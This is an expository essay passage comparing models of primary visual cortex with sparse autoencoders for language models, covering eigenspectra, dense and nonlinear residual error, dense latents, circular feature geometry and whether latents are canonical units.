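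The exponent determines how much variance the later components hold. If variance falls as 1/n over 10,000 components, the first 100 hold 53% of it and the remaining 9,900 hold 47%. If it falls as 1/n^1.5, the first 100 hold 93%. Small errors in estimating the spectrum therefore change the later components' share a lot. Pospisil and Pillow later re-estimated the mouse spectrum and concluded that variance falls faster across the later components than Stringer and colleagues had reported, so the leading components hold more of it.

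Activity can have many more dimensions than features, so a power-law spectrum does not necessarily reflect many rare features. If 100 neurons each respond only when a bar is at their own position, and the bar appears equally often at all 100 positions, the activity has 99 dimensions with equal variance, even though a single number, the position of the bar, describes it completely. Data can also have more features than dimensions. The artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues contain 3,200 features but have only 100 dimensions, and therefore at most 100 principal components.

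A small variance also does not mean that a feature is rare. A component with a variance of 0.01 might reflect a feature that shifts the activity by 0.1 up or down on every image, or one that is active on 1% of images with a strength of 1. The eigenspectrum is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to check whether activity along the component is near zero for most images, with occasional large values.

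The spectrum shows that a model with a few dozen components must miss some of what V1 encodes about images. It is less clear whether more dimensions would improve V1 models. *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality* reports that networks whose activity spreads over more dimensions better predicted responses in higher visual areas of monkeys and humans. The paper found no such effect in monkey V1, but that experiment used simple synthesized textures, which may not need many dimensions.

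### Neurons that rarely fire

In cortex, a rare feature could have its own neuron that hardly ever fires. Shoham and colleagues reviewed the evidence for such neurons in 2006 and compared the neurons to dark matter. Olshausen and Field's 85% estimate also depends on these neurons.

Showing more images reveals rarely responsive neurons only slowly. A neuron that responds to one natural image in 1,000 has a 61% chance of staying silent through an experiment with 500 images. Some of the unresponsive neurons in the Allen Institute's mouse survey may respond this rarely, but the survey cannot show how many.

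Silent neurons would explain why experimenters have an incomplete picture of V1, but not why models fail for the neurons they recorded. In the macaque recordings by Cadena and colleagues, the best model missed image-driven variation that made up about 20% of the single-trial variance. Rare features could contribute to this gap only if they affected the recorded neurons.

A rare feature could in principle have a large effect. If a neuron's response rises by ten times its usual standard deviation on one image in 1,000, that feature adds about 10% to the neuron's variance. But Cadena and colleagues repeated only 75 images often enough to separate signal from noise, and a set that small has only about a 7% chance of including an image with the feature. Unless each neuron responds to many different rare features, most of the 20% that the model missed probably comes from something that occurs in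 more images.

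## Is the unexplained part dense or nonlinear computation?

Much of the activity that V1 models and sparse autoencoders leave unexplained seems to occur on ordinary inputs, so rare features explain it poorly. If the dense-computation account is correct, the system uses this activity.

This explanation makes two claims, that the unexplained computation is dense and that it is nonlinear, and either could be true without the other. A computation is dense if many components take part at once, and nonlinear if its output isn't a weighted sum of its inputs. Averaging the brightness of an image is dense but linear, because it adds up every pixel with the same weight. A cell that fires only when two particular edges appear together computes something nonlinear but not dense. Density is the main difficulty for a sparse autoencoder, which can use only a few latents at a time, while a V1 model that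 begins with a weighted sum of pixels has more trouble with nonlinearity.

### What a sparsity limit leaves out

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, calculate how much of a dense component a sparse autoencoder must lose. They model an activation as the sum of two parts. One is a fixed direction, which stands for a recurring cue such as the word "wait" in a chain of reasoning. The other is a random Gaussian component spread evenly over m further directions, all at right angles to each other. They give the autoencoder a perfect dictionary, with one latent for each direction, so any loss comes only from the sparsity limit.

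If the autoencoder keeps only the K largest coefficients, the share of the spread-out component that it captures is on average at most

(K/m) × (2 ln(2m) + 2).

With K = 60 and m = 3,500, the bound is 34%, but a direct calculation gives about 13%. The bound is higher because it treats every retained coefficient as equal to the largest. The autoencoder still reconstructs the cue well, because the cue needs only one latent, which will usually be among the 60 largest.

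A penalty on the size of the coefficients can prevent the autoencoder from recovering even more of the component. If the component has a typical length of b, each of its m coefficients has a typical size of b/√m, and the penalty sets every coefficient below λ/2 to zero. For λ = 0.1b, the autoencoder can recover at most 48% of the component when m is 400, 5% when m is 1,600 and 0.3% when m is 3,600, according to Ma and colleagues' bound.

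The calculation doesn't account for real dictionaries having more latents than the activation has dimensions. Some of the extra latents may happen to point close to the dense component on a given input. But widening the dictionary helps only slowly, as Gao and colleagues found with Gaussian vectors.

A dictionary could therefore capture the cue for a process without capturing the process itself. Ma and colleagues studied latents that were much more active on reasoning than on other text, in 22 combinations of model, layer and data set. Inserting a few associated words into non-reasoning text activated 45 to 90% of these latents. None of the latents they examined met their criteria for tracking reasoning itself. They point out that many latents together could still carry information about reasoning that can't be found in any single one.

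### Splitting the error with a linear map

Engels and colleagues studied the errors of published autoencoders for three language models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 tokens of each, because autoencoders reconstruct early tokens more easily. This left about 247,000 activations. They used 150,000 of these to fit a linear map that predicts the error vector from the activation, and tested the map on the other 97,000.

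Some of the error should be predictable in this way if the dictionary lacks certain directions. An autoencoder that never reconstructs a direction u leaves the activation's component along u in its error, and this component is a linear function of the activation.

The linear maps had an R² between 0.15 and 0.72, depending on the autoencoder, and did worse for wider dictionaries. They did more than undo shrinkage. Gemma reconstructions were about 10% too short, but the cosine between the predicted error and the activation was only about 0.5. If the maps had only been undoing shrinkage, it would have been near 1, because the predicted error would have pointed in the same direction as the activation.

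These R² values are averages over the entries of the error vector. Shi and colleagues warn that such an average can differ from the share of the total error variance that the map explains. Suppose the error has two entries, with variances of 9 and 1, and the map explains 20% of the first entry's variance and all of the second's. The average R² is 0.6, but the map explains only 28% of the total variance.

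The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction. A linear function of the activation explained 70 to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length. Engels and colleagues show why this could happen if the error is a sum of missing features. If the features are at right angles to each other and each is either off or active with a fixed strength s, each active feature adds s² to the squared length, so a linear readout can predict the squared length by adding s² for each active feature.

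They call the part of the error that the linear map fails to predict "nonlinear error". In the two middle layers with the most autoencoders, nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries got wider at a fixed sparsity, while the predictable part shrank. In other layers, nonlinear error also fell somewhat.

One of the two is the Gemma 2 9B layer whose fitted error curve levels off at 0.186. With 16,384 latents, its total error is 0.31 of the variance and the two parts are about equal, so the remainder would be about 0.15. If the remainder stays at that level, its share of the error would rise from half to about 70% at a million latents.

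Engels and colleagues then trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error from the 16,384-latent dictionary to test whether the two parts contain different things. The autoencoder for the remainder left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable by an automated test. The length of the remainder was also harder to predict from the activation. All three results suggest that the remainder contains fewer unlearned features. But the differences between the new autoencoders are small and come from one layer of one model. Both autoencoders also left more than half the variance unexplained, so neither part looks like a clean sum of a few features.

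Both parts of the error affect the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues inserted a reconstruction into Gemma 2 9B and added back one part, the model's prediction loss fell roughly in proportion to that part's size. The predictable part may have lowered the loss slightly more, relative to its size.

### Absent features, a dense term and introduced error

To interpret the split, Engels and colleagues assume that an activation is a sparse sum of features plus a dense term that doesn't fit into any small set of directions. The autoencoder learns the most common features, imperfectly. Its error then has three parts:

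error = absent features + dense term + introduced error.

The introduced error is the difference between the learned features as the autoencoder reconstructs them and as they really are.

If the absent features and the dense term lie in directions orthogonal to those of the learned features, a linear map can predict both exactly, and the remainder is only introduced error. A wide enough dictionary leaves no features absent, so whatever is still linearly predictable is the dense term.

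For the Gemma layer, the fitted curve levels off at about 0.19 and the remainder is about 0.15, so the dense term would be only 3 or 4% of the variance. Most of the error that remains after widening the autoencoder would come from the autoencoder itself. This estimate is rough because it is a small difference between two uncertain numbers. The name "nonlinear error" can easily mislead, because the dense term in this model belongs to the *linear* part of the error.

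The estimate depends on the assumption that no linear map can predict any of the introduced error. Engels and colleagues consider this reasonable because an autoencoder is a nonlinear function, and note that they will overestimate the dense term if it is wrong. Shrinkage partly violates the assumption, since a linear map can predict a uniform shortening.

Superposition can also cause the opposite mistake, in which an ordinary absent feature is counted as nonlinear error. In the earlier example, two features share one dimension, h = f₁ − f₂. If the dictionary has learned only f₁, the error is −f₂. A linear function of h can recover at most half of that error's variance, so at least half is counted as "nonlinear error". The remainder is therefore only what a linear map fails to predict, and it can contain introduced error, absent features that overlap with others, or a nonlinear representation.

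Engels and colleagues tested their interpretation on data whose composition they controlled. They took an autoencoder's reconstructions as the new activations and passed them through the autoencoder again. They simulated a dense term by adding noise to the input, and simulated introduced error by adding noise to the output. Their estimates correlated with the corresponding added noise at 0.98 for the dense term and 0.90 for introduced error. The same test failed on sums of random vectors, even without added noise, so we can trust it for real activations only if those activations resemble the autoencoder's reconstructions.

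Even a perfect estimate of the dense term would not show what role it plays. Engels and colleagues define it broadly enough to include both Gaussian noise and nonlinear features, so it fits both the noise and dense-computation accounts.

### Two attempts to reduce the remainder

If the remainder came from choosing the wrong coefficients, better coefficients should reduce it. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary fixed and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a search that picks coefficients for each activation step by step. This lowered the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but left the remainder almost unchanged. They suggest the search mainly corrects easy errors such as shrinkage. The result doesn't show that the remainder comes from the network itself, because the learned directions could be wrong, or 60 latents could be too few.

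Engels and colleagues had more success with information from elsewhere in the network. They used autoencoder reconstructions of the preceding residual stream, attention output and MLP output to predict the remainder, and explained between 4 and 14% of it. The autoencoder's own output at the same layer predicted 50%, but this figure is partly circular because the remainder is defined partly in terms of that output.

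### Latents that are active much of the time

More direct evidence of dense structure comes from latents that are active far more often than a sparse feature should be. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) defines a dense latent as one that is active on more than 10% of tokens. Researchers had not known whether such latents were useful or accidents of training.

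Sun and colleagues took the dense latents of an autoencoder for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions they span from the activations, and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new autoencoder learned dense latents again. The dense latents must therefore reflect something in Gemma's activations.

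Dense latents may still get their form from the autoencoder. They tend to occur in antipodal pairs, which point in nearly opposite directions. Gao and colleagues had noticed opposing latents in GPT-2 small, where the less active one always seemed uninterpretable. They guessed that training had failed and that one latent was cancelling the other's mistakes. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, explains the pairs as a consequence of the training objective, so they can appear even when training succeeds.

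For example, suppose activations vary along a single line and take the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and coefficients can't be negative. One latent can represent all three values if the fixed offset is −1. Its coefficients are then 0, 1 and 2, with an average penalty of 1. Two opposite latents with no offset need coefficients of 1, 0 and 1, with an average penalty of only 2/3. The pair has the lower penalty, although the data contain only one quantity.

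Several kinds of dense latent have an identifiable role. Some track how far a token is from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence, which is information a model always needs. Gao and colleagues had found similar latents in GPT-2 small. Of the two densest, one was more active later in the text and the other earlier, and the limit on active latents seemed to switch both off at low values. In layer 25 of Gemma, 21 of the dense latents (20%) each raise or lower the probability of a large set of next tokens that begin with the same letter.

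Another group regulates the model's confidence. Sun and colleagues looked for latents aligned with directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts. Only 0.4% of the latents in layer 25 met this criterion, but they made up 40% of the dense latents. Removing one such direction from the activations noticeably lowered the entropy of the predictions, meaning the model became more confident.

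The likely mechanism involves RMSNorm, which rescales an activation according to its length. Suppose an activation has a component of 3 that favours one word over others, and a component of 4 at right angles that favours no word. Its length is 5, so dividing by the length reduces the first component to 0.6. Without the second component, the length is 3 and the first component becomes 1, which makes the word more probable relative to the others. Consistent with this, the effect on entropy became much smaller when Sun and colleagues held the rescaling fixed. The direction is dense, and the model uses it through a nonlinear step.

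A third group, mainly in middle layers, may have no fixed meaning. Its latents stay active over long stretches of text and seem to mark the current topic. In one passage, a pair of latents switched between facts about casinos and the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair switched between healthcare and press conferences. Sun and colleagues steered the model by strengthening one latent of a pair, then asked another language model which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For the pairs that steered best, the judge model rated 2 to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same passage, and 53 to 80% when they came from other passages. A list of features with constant meanings would describe such latents badly. Sun and colleagues can't rule out that the latents have a general meaning that is hard to put into words.

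They explain fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some of the others are mixtures of sparse features. All these latents are in the part of the activation that the autoencoder reconstructs, so they show that language models use dense signals, but not that the residual is made of them. The autoencoder can represent a signal along a single direction with only one or two latents, whereas a component spread over thousands of directions would mostly stay in the residual.

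### Giving a dense direction its own channel

Engels and colleagues suggest adding a small dense channel to autoencoders to capture what sparse features describe poorly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) tries this with one direction, the first principal component. At certain tokens, language models produce enormous values in a few entries of the activation, and these can put up to 99.9% of the variance along that direction.

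The dominant direction distorts explained variance. If it holds a share w of the variance, the total unexplained fraction is

FVU = w × FVU₁ + (1 − w) × FVU_rest,

where FVU₁ is the unexplained fraction along that direction and FVU_rest is the fraction in all other directions. Autoencoders reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term nearly vanishes. In Qwen 2.5 7B, w is about 0.999, and Delisle and Tan's autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variance while leaving 33% of the rest unexplained.

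The autoencoder also splits this one direction among dozens of latents, and the split depends on the random starting values. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents whose removal harmed the model most had no counterpart in a second training run. A researcher who selected latents by importance would mostly study arbitrary pieces of a dense component.

Delisle and Tan then subtracted the dominant direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. The error in the remaining directions fell by 33.9% in Qwen, but by only 0.8 to 4.9% in the other models they tested. One dense direction therefore explains little of the residual in most models. A channel with many directions might do better, but they did not test one.

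Their results also indicate that the part outside the dominant direction has some sparse structure and is not entirely dense. With 64 active latents, the standard autoencoders reconstructed this part better than even the best 64 principal components for each activation, although 12 to 33% of its variance remained unexplained.

### Surround effects and normalization in V1

The standard model of V1 already includes divisive normalization, a dense and nonlinear computation that can account for the effects of a stimulus's surroundings.

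Suppose a bar in the receptive field gives a neuron a squared drive of 100 and also adds 100 to the normalization sum, and σ² is 20. The response is 100/120, or 0.83. A textured background adds nothing to the neuron's own drive but adds 60 to the sum, so the response falls by a third to 100/180, or 0.56. This reduction is close to the average that Knierim and Van Essen measured. The background alone produces no response, so a linear model, which adds the two separate responses, would predict 0.83 for the combination.

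Many neurons take part in this computation, yet one line of algebra describes it, so a dense computation can have a short description. The difficulty is finding which neurons belong in the sum and with what weights. The textbook version weights all orientations equally. *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* learned the weights from macaque responses to natural images, and found that features within the receptive field are suppressed mostly by others with a similar orientation. The model predicted responses better than earlier models without learned normalization, though not quite as well as a deep network.

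### Nonlinear dendrites

Some of the nonlinearity may arise before a neuron combines all its inputs. Most of a cortical neuron's synapses are on its dendrites, branches that can amplify signals locally. Suppose a branch passes on a signal only when its input exceeds 1. Two inputs of 0.6 have an effect if they arrive on the same branch, where they add up to 1.2, but not if they arrive on separate branches. A model that adds up all of a neuron's inputs with fixed weights can't distinguish these two cases.

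In 2013, Spencer Smith and colleagues recorded directly from dendrites in the visual cortex of mice. Visual stimuli triggered local dendritic spikes that were tuned to orientation. When the researchers suppressed these spikes, the voltage in the cell body became less selective for orientation. Dendritic nonlinearity is therefore part of how these cells respond to images.

In a 2021 simulation study, Beniaguev, Segev and London trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed model of one cortical pyramidal cell, and needed five to eight layers to do it well. When they removed from the model a type of receptor largely responsible for amplification in dendrites, a single hidden layer was enough. The study shows what a neuron can compute when it receives random synaptic input, but V1 cells may use only a small part of this capacity when an animal looks at natural scenes.

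### How much do deep networks add?

A deep network can learn all these nonlinearities together without anyone specifying them. In 2019, Cadena and colleagues compared several models on 166 V1 neurons in awake macaques viewing natural images. A single linear filter followed by a pointwise nonlinearity captured about 16% of the explainable variance. A bank of standard V1 filters that included energy-model units captured about 46%. Deep networks captured about half, whether the researchers trained them on the neural data or used features from a network trained to recognize objects.

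Moving from the linear filter to the deep networks added about 34 percentage points, so nonlinearity accounts for at least a third of the explainable variance in these neurons. About 30 of those points came with the filter bank, whose nonlinearities physiologists already knew. Only the last few points depended on something in the deep networks that nobody had named.

About half of the explainable variance was still unaccounted for, and progress since then has been slow. The best V1 model in the 2024 study by Cadena, Willeke and colleagues did about equally well, although the two studies used different recordings, so their scores are not strictly comparable. The missing half might be further nonlinear computation that models would need more data to learn. Small eye movements may also contribute. The best model did much worse in V4, which leaves much more room there for computation that current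 networks don't perform.

A wrong model can also score well on one type of image, so it matters whether its predictions hold for other types. In 2025, Eric Wang and colleagues published a network trained on recordings from mice watching natural movies. It also predicted responses to types of stimuli it was not trained on, such as moving dots and noise patterns. A model that had learned only the statistics of natural movies would probably fail on these. The network receives the animal's eye position, pupil size and running speed as well as the movie, so its accuracy does not come from visual computation alone.

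### Does a better prediction identify the computation?

A deep network that predicts a neuron's responses well shows that they depend on the image in some regular way. It doesn't show what the neuron computes, because the network may have millions of parameters and very different networks can give almost the same predictions. For example, a 2019 network trained on neurons' responses predicted V1 about as well as one trained on labelled photographs.

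Smaller models make the computation easier to examine. Cowley, Stan, Pillow and Smith built a network with 60 million parameters to predict neurons in macaque V4, then compressed it into separate models of single neurons. Each had roughly 12,000 parameters, about 5,000 times fewer, and predicted almost as well. V1 models could also be compressed strongly. Much of the apparent complexity of deep models of cortex therefore comes from how researchers build them.

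The compact V4 models had similar filters in their early stages but combined the filters' outputs differently. One model neuron responded to small dots, and Cowley and colleagues could trace how it did so through its few remaining filters. Their description gives the neuron's preferred stimulus, as a feature model is meant to, and also the steps of the computation.

This is still a description of the model, and the real neuron might produce the same responses through a different mechanism. In the normalization example, the response could fall from 0.83 to 0.56 because inhibitory cells divide it, or because neighbouring cells provide less excitation than normal. Both circuits can fit the same recordings, and a compact model trained on them would tend to use whichever mechanism was easier to express with its filters. Cowley and colleagues therefore present the mechanism of their dot detector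 as a hypothesis about the circuit in V4, to be tested experimentally.

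## Is the basic unit of description wrong?

A list of features may reproduce activity that the system builds from something else, just as a compact model may predict a neuron's responses through the wrong mechanism. If features are the wrong unit, the account of the activity they already predict is in doubt, as well as the activity left unexplained. Adding rare features, reducing noise or including a dense term would not fix this, because each keeps the existing features.

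Suppose a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle, like the hand of a 24-hour clock. An autoencoder that can use only one latent per input must cover the circle with separate directions. With 7 evenly spaced latents it explains about 94% of the variance, and with 28 it explains more than 99%. Each latent has a clear meaning, such as early morning or late afternoon, so a researcher might count 28 features even though the network represents one variable, the angle. An autoencoder that can use two latents at once can reconstruct every time of day exactly with only four, pointing up, down, left and right. Explained variance hardly distinguishes this description from the one with 28 latents.

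### Must every feature be a single direction?

In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith separates two ideas behind sparse autoencoders, superposition and the linear representation hypothesis. He considers superposition relatively uncomplicated, but he thinks people often state the linear representation hypothesis so vaguely that they conflate versions of very different plausibility. The modest version is that networks represent many of the variables in their computations, called features, as directions. The strong feature hypothesis is, roughly, that such features make up everything the network represents and computes.

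An example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett shows how the strong version could fail. A chess program's designer says the program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This description may predict its play well, even though no part of it represents that rule and the habit results from many other parts working together. If a language model has habits like this, no dictionary of directions would list them, however wide it was. Smith later wrote that he should have been more confident, and that a better title would have said the hypothesis is wrong. The argument in his post is conceptual, though, so it can't establish how much of any particular network is impossible to describe with features.

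Chris Olah gave a partial reply in 2024, in the same Anthropic notes as his argument about rare features. He conceded that his team's earlier definition had mixed two claims, that each feature is one-dimensional and that features behave linearly. He thinks the second matters far more. Linearity requires that features combine by addition and that scaling a feature changes its intensity but not its meaning. Features arranged in a circle can meet both requirements. If the days of the week lie on a circle around the origin, moving outwards from Tuesday gives a stronger Tuesday, and moving around the circle gives another day.

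In Olah's view, features still add together, but a feature's contribution to the sum may be a point on a shape instead of a multiple of one direction. Single directions can therefore be the wrong unit even if the additive model is right. He expects most interpretability methods to need little change in that case. If features did not add together, researchers would have to rethink basic questions such as how to read a network's weights.

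Olah also gives a reason not to dismiss small principal components as noise. When the first few components of some activations show a clean shape, the remaining ones may be part of the same feature. Neighbouring points on a smooth shape have nearly parallel directions, and the network may bend the shape into further dimensions to keep them distinguishable.

Features that a single linear step cannot read are a harder case. *From Flat to Hierarchical* describes an autoencoder that picks latents one after another, each based only on what the earlier ones left unexplained. According to the paper, existing autoencoders cannot faithfully capture concepts arranged in a hierarchy, and the stepwise version recovers meaningful features that a single linear reading misses. Engels and colleagues found that a stepwise search helped little, but they applied it to a dictionary already trained with an ordinary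 encoder.

### Circles, counts and tiles

The best-known multidimensional features are circles. In a 2024 paper, Joshua Engels, Eric Michaud and others reported that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles and use these circles for calendar arithmetic. To find the day two days after Saturday, a model can rotate Saturday's position by two sevenths of a turn. The paper calls a feature irreducible if it can't be split into lower-dimensional features that are either independent or never active together.

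A language model can also use a curve to count. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line in text of fixed width. The model has to count the characters already in the line, although its input is tokens. It represents the count as a position on a curved, low-dimensional shape, or manifold. It gets this count by adding up token lengths, and attention heads then "twist" the curve to compute the distance to the end of the line. The model arranges its estimates so that a linear boundary separates breaking the line from continuing it. The researchers confirmed this account with interventions, and also found character sequences that disrupt the count, which they compare to visual illusions.

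Sparse latents divide this curve into pieces. Each latent responds to a limited range of counts, much as a place cell in the brain responds when an animal is in one part of a room. The latents are a valid description, but they make the computation look complicated. If 30 latents cover the count and another 30 cover the line width, describing the comparison between them may take up to 900 connections. The geometric description is simply that the model compares two positions. Gurnee and colleagues recommend using both descriptions.

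*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines whether dictionaries usually divide shapes in this way. In the paper's terms, a dictionary captures a shape if a small, fixed group of latents spans the space containing it and is active for every point on it, like the four latents on the clock. It tiles the shape if different latents cover different regions. In an intermediate state, which the paper calls dilution, many latents overlap and no small group captures the shape.

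The first experiment used artificial 128-dimensional activations built from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. Dictionaries of 512 latents captured the shapes best when about four latents could be active at once. Unrelated shapes had to share latents when fewer could be active, and redundant latents became active at every point when many more could.

They then trained five designs of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, and analysed only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For known shapes, such as those for colours, temperatures and years, they added latents one at a time and measured how much of the shape the group reconstructed. Reconstruction kept improving until the number of latents was much larger than the number of dimensions the shape occupies. Current dictionaries are therefore in the diluted state. In most designs, some of the latents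 for years followed the last digit, so they were active every ten years, and others followed the decade.

These shapes belong to the *explained* part of the activations. A dictionary that reconstructs them well must preserve their geometry, but a researcher who inspects latents one by one won't see it. Grouping latents by the similarity of their directions did not work, but Bhalla and colleagues recovered some shapes afterwards by finding latents that tend to be active together or to exclude each other, after accounting for how often each is active alone. They call this method a workaround because many latents take part in several shapes. Some tiles may also be genuine units. A network that predicts text has to produce the last digit of a year, so it might well have a feature for years ending in 7.

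### Do circles come from correlated words?

A circle can appear without any circular variable in the network. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) traces the circles to how often words occur together. January occurs near February and December more often than near August. Suppose the correlation between two months depends only on how many months apart they are. The matrix of correlations then has a regular structure whose principal components are sine and cosine waves around the year. If neighbouring months are the most strongly correlated, the largest components, apart from one shared by all the months, are the waves that complete one cycle per year. Month i then has the coordinates

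(cos(2πi/12), sin(2πi/12)),

which place the twelve months on a circle. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the proof to other kinds of symmetry and conclude that learned geometry often follows from symmetry in the data.

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show how compression can produce a circle from separate one-dimensional features. They recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in each of about 1.6 million Wikipedia passages, and trained an autoencoder to compress each record into 1,000 numbers. Each feature in these data is the presence or absence of one word, yet the directions the autoencoder learned for the names of the months formed a circle.

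The autoencoder gains from this arrangement because overlap between directions can help when features occur together, whereas it only caused errors in the earlier example with three features in a plane. If "December" and "Christmas" often occur together and have similar directions, reading the direction for "Christmas" picks up correct evidence from "December". If a passage mentions every month, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel. The effect was strong for words associated with the Beatles. The autoencoder barely reconstructed "Beatles" when the word appeared alone, but the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of passages containing it. When the middle layer was larger, the directions for the months moved towards right angles and the circle disappeared.

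On this reading, the months are twelve ordinary features, and a dictionary with twelve latents has the right units. The circle results from the way the network saves space. But correlation cannot explain every circle. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network on modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, using data in which no numbers were correlated. The network still formed a circle, because it represented the sine and cosine of an angle and calculated with them. Accuracy fell from 100% to 94% when they kept only the directions carrying these values, and to 3% when they removed only those directions.

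They therefore distinguish features that code the presence of something from features that code a value. To tell them apart, they check whether a shape matches the pattern in which its features occur together. If it does, compression may have produced the shape. If the shape appears without correlation, the network has probably learned the values for a task. The test is less decisive in a language model, which may learn a circle of weekdays through correlation and then use it for arithmetic, so the origin of a shape doesn't determine whether it is a unit of the computation. Correlation explains character counts less easily, because the count at a given point in a line isn't a word that occurs near other words.

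As another test, Olah suggested checking whether a model represents midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, which would be evidence for a continuous feature. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) concluded that the regions between weekdays probably do not represent anything meaningful. The model's sensitivity to small changes rose between the days, in a pattern that repeated seven times around the ring, as expected if the days were seven separate states. According to the paper, the effect of the days' own words on the output explains much of this pattern, though not all of it, and weekdays may be an unusually discrete case. Bhalla and colleagues found that moving an activation from Wednesday to Thursday changed the model's predictions smoothly. This fits either view, because gradually mixing two separate states could have the same effect.

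### Are latents canonical units?

If latents are the network's basic units, a larger dictionary should contain the same latents as a smaller one, plus rare ones that the smaller one had no room for. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders find a complete set of units that cannot be broken down further.

To test whether a smaller dictionary was complete, Leask added latents to it from a larger one. Some improved the smaller dictionary because they carried information it lacked. Others could only replace existing latents that behaved similarly. The test therefore offers a way to distinguish the larger dictionary's new features from its new versions of old ones, which can't be done just by counting latents.

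To test whether latents break down further, Leask trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of the first dictionary's latents. This "meta" autoencoder rebuilds those directions from a short list of shared parts. For example, a latent for Marie Curie might be a sum of parts for scientists, women and France. Latents from large dictionaries often decomposed this way, into parts resembling the latents of a smaller dictionary. The smaller dictionary's latents might decompose too, so they aren't necessarily the basic units. Leask recommends looking for other methods of finding basic units, or choosing a dictionary size that suits the task.

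Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend the idea of basic units in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is exactly a sparse sum of "atomic" features, with at most K active at a time. If the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, any smaller dictionary that also describes every activation exactly must use at least 2K features on some inputs. They illustrate why combining features can make descriptions longer with the example of someone who always sees a tree beside a pavement. A single word for the pair saves space at first, but describing a tree on its own then takes two words, one for the pair and one for the missing pavement.

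In their theory, a dictionary too small for all the atoms should learn the most common ones and keep them as it grows. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. In dictionaries of roughly 4,000 latents, about 70% of the latents had matches in all five larger sizes. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their latents, while principal components mostly shared none and never more than 15%. In some hierarchies, a broad latent disappeared as the dictionary grew and returned at a larger size, which suggests that some feature splitting is temporary.

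These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that latents are arbitrary. But the theory assumes an exact sum, while trained dictionaries leave a residual. Stable latents may also reflect regularities in the texts that the model doesn't use as units. The remaining 30% of the small dictionaries' latents still need an explanation.

### What recurs when training starts again

Training the same autoencoder twice from different random starting values is a stricter test because the data and the network stay the same. Paulo and Belrose, cited by Delisle and Tan, found that only about 30% of latents recurred between runs on Llama 3 8B. Some of this disagreement arises because the training objective lets the autoencoder split a dominant direction arbitrarily. In GPT-2, penalizing the size of the coefficients raised the recurrence rate of the 50 most important latents from 6% to 95%, with almost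 no change in reconstruction.

Even after Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from the autoencoder's task, only 44 to 68% of the latents in the whole dictionary recurred between runs, depending on the model. They counted a latent as recurring if its cosine with some latent in the other run was at least 0.7, so even a recurring latent may point in a noticeably different direction in each run.

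*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared 96 training runs and found that individual unstable latents rarely reappeared, but the low-dimensional spaces that groups of them spanned did. This is possible because different sets of directions can span the same space. For example, two maps of a town can describe the same plane even if one uses north and east as its axes and the other uses northeast and southeast.

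Bhalla and colleagues expect this pattern if networks use shapes, because the same circle can be tiled in many equally good ways. The stable unit would then be the space in which the shape lies. But the spaces could recur even if the network didn't treat each one as a unit, because activations vary more in some directions than in others, and any method that reconstructs them well has to cover the directions with the most variance. A group of ordinary one-dimensional features that training fails to separate would also produce the same pattern. Delisle and Tan also cite Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that the stable latents carry most of the signal relevant to reconstruction and prediction. If so, unstable latents cast more doubt on the count of features than on the explained variance.

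### Units that span layers and attention heads

Describing a network one layer at a time is also a choice of unit. If a network computes a property at layer 3 and later layers keep using it, separate dictionaries for each layer may include that property many times. Cross-layer transcoders, which improved Anthropic's replacement score, avoid some of this repetition because one latent can contribute to the outputs of several layers.

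Spanning layers doesn't by itself make latents canonical. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained single-layer and cross-layer transcoders on a small language model, with dictionary sizes of about 4,000 and 32,000. The number of latents in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size in both designs. They confirmed that much of this growth consisted of old latents splitting.

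Attention layers raise the same problem. They consist of several heads, each of which copies information from selected earlier tokens. Researchers usually analyse one head at a time, but several heads can share a computation, in which case the head is the wrong unit as well. Dictionaries of activations have so far handled such shared computations poorly, which is one reason Bushnaq and colleagues looked for units in the weights.

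### Decomposing the weights

An activation is the result of a computation, and the weights carry the computation out. Parameter decomposition tries to split the weights into parts such that the network needs only a few of them on any input. It begins by writing each weight matrix W as a sum,

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

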